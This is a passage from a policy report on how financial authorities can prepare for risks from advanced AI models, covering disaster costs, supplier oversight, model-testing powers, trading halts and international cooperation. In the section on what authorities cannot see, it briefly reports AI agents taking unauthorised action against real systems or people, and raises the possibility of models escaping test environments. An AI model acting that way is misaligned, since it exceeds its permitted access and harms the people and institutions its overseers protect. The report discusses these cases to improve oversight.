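That belief would be harder to sustain in a worse disaster. British output fell by about 6% in 2008–09 and about 10% in 2020. Suppose output fell by 30% in a country that produces 100 a year, has public debt of 100 and balances its budget with taxes of 35. Output falls to 70 and taxes to 24.5. If the state also spends an extra 15 on support, its debt rises to 125.5, or 179% of its reduced output. Investors might still lend if they expected a quick recovery. But a guarantee cannot produce electricity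 or vaccines, and if goods are scarce, extra public spending mainly raises prices.

### What a small chance of a huge loss is worth

The expected yearly cost of such a disaster is its probability each year multiplied by the loss. If a loss of 30% of GDP has a 0.1% chance each year, the expected cost is 0.03% of GDP a year. If the chance is 1%, the expected cost is ten times as high, at 0.3%. In an economy of £3 trillion, about the size of Britain's, the two costs would be £900 million and £9 billion a year.

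If the government could halve the risk for £1 billion a year, the programme would save an expected £450 million a year at a probability of 0.1% and £4.5 billion at 1%. The savings would equal the cost at about 0.22%, but no expert panel can reliably distinguish 0.1% from 0.3%. The Delphi figures do not help, because they concern losses that could be hundreds of times smaller.

The duration of the loss matters too. Britain took about five years to regain its output of early 2008, but only about two to recover from the much deeper fall of 2020. If output fell by 30% in the first year and then stayed 15% below normal for nine more, the total loss would be 5.5 times the first year's loss, and the break-even probability would fall to about 0.04%. These calculations also understate the value of preparation, because they leave out deaths and don't account for people valuing money more when they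 have lost much of their income.

Kerbl places the governance of superintelligence outside financial authorities' main job but still wants regulators to stay aware of its possible effects. Leaving prevention to other bodies makes sense, because a central bank has no special skill in controlling AI systems, and staff who worked on this would have less time for ordinary bank failures, which are far more common.

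But a financial authority has to keep payments running after a disaster, whatever caused it. Suppose that 5 of the 30 percentage points of lost output come from failed payments and credit, and that a backup system would prevent half of this loss. In the £3 trillion economy, the backup would save £75 billion if the disaster happened. The expected saving would be £75 million a year at an annual probability of 0.1%, and £750 million at 1%. A financial authority can therefore justify a modest budget for the backup even on the lower estimate, without taking a view on how to govern superintelligence. The backup would also help in a storm or an ordinary cyber-attack.

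### Measuring resilience

A country can also measure how well it would cope with a disaster without first estimating how likely the disaster is. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators of vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. Vulnerability covers conditions that make harm worse, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity is the ability to respond straight after a shock, for instance with medical stockpiles or enough cybersecurity staff. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term changes, such as stricter security standards or checks on who buys synthetic DNA.

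Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, for cyber-attacks and for chemical and biological attacks. The exercise suggested that the country could benefit from better medical stockpiles and supply chains, checks on purchases of dangerous materials, and more consistent cybersecurity across government. They did not give Australia an overall score because they had no agreed standard of adequate resilience for comparison, up-to-date information was often hard to find, and they found no cybersecurity index with usable detail.

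Indicators can also measure the wrong things. The Global Health Security Index, one of the study's main sources for biological risks, ranked the United States and Britain first and second for preparedness in 2019, yet both had high death rates from Covid-19. They had laboratories and plans, but the index could not show how well leaders would use them or whether the public would cooperate. Measures based on real tests are therefore more convincing than lists of plans and resources.

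The framework does not yet cover finance. A finance ministry could extend it with questions such as these.

| Question | Possible test | Disasters in which it matters |
|---|---|---|
| How long can payments run without mains power? | Switch the main sites to generators and count the days of fuel | Power failure, loss of control |
| Can people buy food if cards and phones fail? | Run a day of cash and offline card payments in one town | Power failure, cyber-attack, loss of control |
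| Can payments continue if half the staff are absent? | Run critical systems with randomly chosen staff sent home | Epidemic |
| Can the state issue emergency guarantees within a day? | Draft the legal documents and time the approvals in a drill | All of them |

Britain already applies part of this idea. The government cannot predict exactly which emergency will occur, so it prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, such as the loss of essential services. It also keeps national stockpiles and response teams that it can use in any emergency. An offline payment system fits this policy well because it would be useful whether a storm, a hostile state or an AI system caused the emergency.

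A country still has to estimate probabilities when it decides how much resilience to buy. Fuel for three days would cover most power failures, while fuel for 30 days would cost far more and help only in very rare ones. A rough judgement is enough for the first three days, but before buying the other 27, the government has to decide whether a month-long outage is likely enough to justify the expense, because the money might do more good if spent on vaccines or spare transformers.

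## The public bodies that gather the evidence and can act on it

Suppose a new AI model can find a flaw in a program that four large banks use to make payments. An AI security institute, a public body that tests advanced models, may be the first to learn what the model can do, but it won't know which banks run the program. The banks' supervisor can find out from their supplier records. The national cyber agency hears about attempted break-ins and can warn the program's maker. If payments slow, the central bank will quickly see the delays in the payment system it runs, and it can lend to banks that run short of cash.

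Other bodies deal with the wider damage. The macroprudential authority can work out how many banks share the weakness and press supervisors to act before an attack. The finance ministry can guarantee debts and spend public money. The emergency-planning office can arrange fuel for generators and help for people who cannot pay for food. Each body has only some of the information, so a country can respond too late even if it has all the powers it needs.

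| Function | United Kingdom | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank | Bank of England | European Central Bank (ECB) and national central banks | Federal Reserve |
| Stability of the whole system | Financial Policy Committee, which can direct regulators | National authorities and the ECB; the European Systemic Risk Board warns and recommends | Financial Stability Oversight Council, which coordinates regulators |
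| Bank supervision | Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England | ECB for the largest eurozone banks, national supervisors for others | Federal Reserve, two other federal agencies and the states |
| Market supervision | Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | National supervisors and a European markets authority | Securities and Exchange Commission and Commodity Futures Trading Commission |
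| Public money | Treasury | Mainly national finance ministries | Treasury and Congress |
| Cyber defence | National Cyber Security Centre | National agencies and the EU agency ENISA | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency |
| Testing of AI models | AI Security Institute | European AI Office, which has legal powers over developers | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), by voluntary agreement |
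| Emergency planning | Cabinet Office | Mainly national governments | Federal Emergency Management Agency |
| Critical suppliers | Treasury designates them, three regulators oversee them | Three European financial authorities designate and oversee them | No similar list, but bank regulators can examine services supplied to banks |

Rodríguez Fernández (2026) compared the existing rules in Spain, the EU and the US in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability*, written for Funcas, a research foundation of the Spanish savings banks. He considers them necessary but insufficient in all three. In his view, the EU has the most detailed rules but has barely begun to apply them, while the US relies on guidance that leaves out the newest kinds of AI.

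Spain created the EU's first national AI supervisor in 2023, but it had only about 30 staff by late 2025. The Bank of Spain has about 3,500 staff, compared with 7,000 at Italy's central bank and more than 10,000 at Germany's. These totals are a rough guide, because central banks have different duties and many of their staff don't work on technology. The Bank of Spain's governor has complained that it has 5% of the technological resources of its larger eurozone peers. A supervisor with so few specialists may be unable to understand an AI system that it has the legal right to inspect.

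Canada and Singapore rely on other countries for the most advanced models. Canada's bank supervisor published a bulletin on such models in April 2026 and updated it in July. The bulletin names Claude Mythos Preview and applies three existing guidelines on cyber risk, operational resilience and outside suppliers, according to Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*. Canada could act this quickly because it was instructing its own banks. Making a US developer hand over test results would be much harder.

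Singapore's central bank also supervises banks, insurers and markets, so it has information that several American agencies would need to share with each other. Rodríguez Fernández reports that by mid-May the central bank was among the authorities that had warned about Mythos or called in bank chiefs. Combining the roles saves time in a crisis, but it leaves fewer independent officials to notice a mistake.

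### Oversight of critical suppliers

A critical third party is a supplier whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. A cloud outage in October 2025 affected many financial firms and showed how much British finance depends on a few suppliers, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*.

A 2023 British law lets the Treasury designate such suppliers as critical third parties. The process usually starts with a regulator's recommendation. The company then has three months to respond, and the Treasury decides within another three, as Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties* explains.

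The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and cover parts of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). By then Britain had designated nine suppliers, including the largest cloud companies but no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

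The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA jointly oversee these suppliers. They can collect information, assess resilience, and make and enforce special rules, according to the UK Government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Their powers cover only those of a supplier's services that matter to the whole financial system. Designation does not mean the regulators endorse a supplier. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) says that banks remain responsible for checking their suppliers and planning for failures.

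Some AI services may come under this regime indirectly, because banks can rent developers' models through the designated clouds, such as Amazon's. If the service counts as critical, regulators can ask Amazon whether the service would keep running after the loss of a data centre. But they have no similar power to ask the model's developer why a new version makes different trading decisions.

In January the Treasury Committee, the MPs who also called for AI stress tests, recommended designating the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). The Treasury has designated cloud companies. It could reasonably argue that AI developers do not yet qualify, since British firms use agents mostly for coding and office work. If those agents stopped working, banks would slow down but could still make payments.

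That argument would no longer hold once several banks relied on one model to approve payments. Designation takes about six months, but Bailey told MPs that developers replace their leading models every two or three months. The Treasury would therefore have to start the process while banks were still testing the service. The regulators are also asking for views by 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of oversight, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

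The EU acted earlier under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which also requires the contract registers described above. The authorities start with those registers, then assess which suppliers the financial sector could least do without. They designated 19 suppliers as critical in November 2025. National Technology's *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* names several, including the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg. Rodríguez Fernández wrongly says the list was still unfinished in mid-2026, but he is right that the powers behind it have limits.

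The European authorities can inspect a designated supplier and recommend changes. If the supplier withholds information or blocks an inspection, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a supplier with annual turnover of €100 billion, that is about €2.7 million a day, or €500 million over six months. If the supplier rejects their recommendations, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the service. But an order that forced 60 banks to leave the same cloud provider at short notice could cause the disruption it was meant to prevent.

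Rodríguez Fernández says the US has no equivalent regime and suggests that the Financial Stability Oversight Council could create one. But a 1962 law does let US bank regulators examine services that outside companies perform for banks. An examiner can inspect a bank's payment processor, for example, but the law does not provide a public list of suppliers on which the whole system depends.

### Powers over AI models

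Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). For a company with turnover of €100 billion, the maximum fine is €3 billion, six times the DORA maximum.

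The Commission's AI Office does the technical work but is not a financial authority, so it may know that a model is good at hacking without knowing which banks depend on it. If the Commission withdrew a model that 40 banks used to detect fraud, it would remove the hacking risk but disrupt those banks' fraud detection. It would therefore need the supervisors' records of which banks use the model before deciding how much notice to give.

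In the US, early access to models began with voluntary agreements, which CAISI has with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Rodríguez Fernández. In June 2026 an executive order called for a further voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. TLT (2026) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute also gives the British government early access.

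But US companies may find it hard to refuse. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. The episode also revealed a new kind of supplier failure for countries that import AI. A bank that ran a critical service on one of those models would have lost it for nearly three weeks because of a decision in Washington, even though the model and the cloud still worked.

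Giving the government access to a model 30 days before its release helps banks only if someone warns them of the flaws it finds. Suppose a bank needs 45 days to test and install a major repair to its payment system. If it learns of the flaw on the first day of the government's access, it is exposed for 15 days after the release, but if officials first spend 20 days deciding whether they may share the information, it is exposed for 35 days.

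### What financial authorities cannot see

Developers know the most about their unreleased models, and most financial authorities have no legal right to that information. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic had given METR internal data, but it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from the published report, saying that publication could speed up other developers.

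This is a plausible reason to keep the evidence from rivals, but a weak one to keep it from a central bank, which doesn't build AI models. The published report does not show whether any financial authority saw the full version. An authority that relied on the public text would have to trust METR's conclusion without being able to check it. METR was also measuring the pace of AI research, so even the full version might not show a supervisor which banking software was at risk.

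The pace of progress still affects how a supervisor should plan. Rodríguez Fernández cites estimates by Britain's AI Security Institute that AI's ability to carry out cyber tasks on its own was doubling every eight months in November 2025 and every 4.7 months by February 2026. That ability grows 2.8-fold in a year at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one. A bank that used the older estimate to plan its defences a year ahead would prepare for attackers about half as capable as those it would face.

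So far financial authorities have obtained such information mainly through special arrangements. Within a day of the Mythos announcement, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of large banks. In May, Anthropic agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, at Bailey's request, on weaknesses that Mythos had found in the financial system. These contacts were quick, but they depended on personal requests and the company's willingness to cooperate. Access to Mythos, which only about 40 organisations had at the time, depended on the same things.

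Rodríguez Fernández wants a standing protocol to settle which public institutes can test a model before release, which financial bodies they should brief, and how to give more defenders access. It would also set how long to wait between finding a flaw and publishing it, so that banks can fix it before attackers learn of it.

Such a protocol would not need to give central banks the details of how a company trains its models. A bank supervisor mainly needs to know:

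- which widely used programs the model can break into, and roughly how much an attempt costs;
- when the developer plans to release it, and when freely available models might catch up;
- whether the model has escaped its test environment or attacked real systems.

According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people in 19 cases across ten test runs. If such an agent reached a payments company, the developer might first tell an AI institute or a cyber agency. A country should decide beforehand who would then call the central bank, including at night.

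### Trading halts at machine speed

Exchanges already stop trading when prices fall too far. In the US, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index stops share trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The halts start automatically, so faster trading does not make them late. But the 15-minute pause is meant to give people time to check the news, find cash and decide whether shares have become cheap.

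Rodríguez Fernández describes a scenario in which banks and hedge funds use similar language models to interpret the news, and a false story leads them all to sell shares. He considers a fall of 10–12% plausible, based on the drop in Japanese shares in August 2024. In the US, such a fall would trigger the first 15-minute trading halt but not the second. If someone disproved the story during the halt and the models' output reflected the correction, buyers would probably return. If the models still relied on the same source, the banks and funds would start selling again when the market reopened.

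Agents could also use a halt to sell something else. A fund that cannot sell American shares may sell government bonds or foreign currency, which are still trading. Others may rush to sell before a halt because they fear being locked in. China introduced market-wide halts on 4 January 2016 and abandoned them within a week. On 7 January, shares fell so quickly that the halts ended the day's trading within half an hour of the opening. Many investors blamed the halts, although worries about China's economy and currency also played a part.

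Halts in single shares can cause a different problem by making funds hard to value. On 24 August 2015 American exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times in fewer than 500 shares and funds. Some funds traded far below the value of their holdings because traders could not work out what a fund was worth when some of the shares it owned had no current price.

The IMF has recommended adjusting trading halts to account for rapid price moves driven by AI. An exchange could lengthen a halt if most of the selling came from automated systems, or require firms to confirm, before they resume trading, that a person has reviewed their AI agents. EU rules already require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Cancelling orders contains one faulty system, but if many firms did it at the same time, their orders to buy would also disappear and prices could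 fall further. Exchanges therefore need to test these controls across many firms at once rather than firm by firm.

Bank deposits have no comparable automatic halt. EU authorities can suspend payments by a failing bank until the end of the next business day, but they must first establish that it is failing or likely to fail. Suppose a bank loses €20 billion to withdrawals steadily over ten hours, and officials need four hours to decide. They can stop the outflow after €8 billion has left. If AI agents withdraw the same €20 billion in one hour, all of it is gone three hours before officials decide. A faster suspension would keep more money in the bank, but if savers expected one, they might withdraw earlier.

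### New powers or better use of old ones

British authorities argue that technology-neutral rules cover most of what banks do with AI. Such rules do not need rewriting whenever a new kind of model appears. A bank is responsible for a bad loan whether it used a clerk, a spreadsheet or a language model to approve it. Regulation Tomorrow reports that the Bank of England's 2023 principles for managing models apply to any technology but include points relevant to AI. The FCA relies on existing duties to treat customers well and to hold senior managers personally responsible.

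Existing rules also let authorities act quickly. In their joint statement on advanced AI in May, British authorities told firms to find and fix flaws faster and at scale, and to manage risks from suppliers and open-source software, according to the FCA. By early September, the FCA had published a review of how a group of firms were dealing with the threat (GRIP, *FCA work in review*, 2026). Parliament might have needed a year or more to pass a law that did the same.

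Rules that depend on the type of technology can go out of date, as a US example shows. In April 2026 three US bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on models. The new version is about half as long, drops the requirement to revalidate models every year and excludes generative AI and AI agents. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended the narrow scope. General duties on risk and suppliers still apply. The exclusion avoids imposing tests designed for credit-scoring formulas on chatbots that can answer the same question in different ways. But it also leaves banks with less specific guidance on these systems than on the models they understand better. Rodríguez Fernández therefore wants interim standards for generative AI.

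The case for new powers is strongest where no single bank can solve the problem. A supervisor can count how many banks depend on one developer, but no bank can reduce that shared dependence by making its competitors choose another supplier. Most banks also cannot force a developer to reveal what an unreleased model can do. Two narrow powers would help: one to obtain information from developers in confidence, and one to oversee developers whose models support critical services.

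Rodríguez Fernández goes further and proposes that any advanced model offered to systemically important banks must be independently tested before release. Testing could catch unreliable behaviour, but attackers would still use other models, including stolen or freely downloadable ones. It could also delay tools that banks need to find flaws in their own systems. A government could limit this delay by setting a deadline for the tests and letting banks use the model for defence in the meantime.

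### Help from outside the country

Very few countries can test the leading models where they are developed. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions with no frontier AI developer, including the EU, for rules on risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibited uses and incident reporting. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were legally binding. Outside the EU, none legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Almost none of the public bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on their findings.

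The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, and consults about 70 others through regional groups. In June 2026 it opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI, and it published the responses in August. Its recommendations do not bind governments, so it relies on agreement among members and on peer reviews. Its review of Spain in November 2025, for example, recommended an analysis of supplier dependence across the country and simpler reporting of cyber incidents.

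Bailey, who also chairs the Financial Stability Board, wrote to the G20 finance ministers and central bank governors in late August. In the letter, he calls cyber risk the most immediate danger that advanced AI poses to finance. According to Wealth Professional, he warns that many countries lack procedures for managing the development and release of such models, and he urges governments to make safe release a priority. The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* reports that he also asks firms to prepare for failures at several companies at once.

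His proposed safeguards include the ability to restore vital systems from "bare metal", meaning computers with nothing installed on them. The Record compares this with a scenario in Britain's National Risk Register, in which attackers overwrite the data of financial infrastructure. Restoring the systems could take years, and people who no longer trusted their account balances might try to withdraw their money.

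The letter also warns that investors are borrowing more to buy shares while AI companies and cloud providers own growing stakes in one another, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026). A large shock could therefore set off several weaknesses at once. Bailey added that weak defences in one country could let an incident there harm others, as PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* reports. Rich countries therefore have a practical reason to help poorer ones, because a small bank abroad may use the same software as their own banks.

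A smaller country can also use the IMF. Its staff review almost every member's economy, usually once a year, and discuss their findings with the finance ministry and the central bank. The IMF also assesses financial systems in more detail, every five or ten years in the countries whose financial systems matter most to other countries and on request elsewhere. Both kinds of review are too infrequent to keep up with new AI models and are better suited to risks that build up slowly, such as a pension system with too much of its money in AI companies. IMF specialists can also help a small central bank run a stress test that it could not design alone.

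A country can use some of larger regulators' work on suppliers. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Bloomberg are on both the British and the EU lists. A central bank elsewhere could seek an agreement to share inspection results, like the one British regulators signed to coordinate oversight of critical suppliers. It would still have to check which data centres its own banks use, because it may learn little about a site in Singapore from an inspection in Ireland.

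Small countries can also bargain together. If one country's banks provide 0.5% of an AI developer's revenue, the developer may ignore that country's request for information. If 12 such countries make the same request, they represent 6%. They could agree that their banks will use a model for critical services only if its developer promises prompt notice of serious incidents and advance notice of major changes. The developer might still refuse, and the banks would then lose a useful tool, so the countries would do better to make the request before their banks depend on the model.
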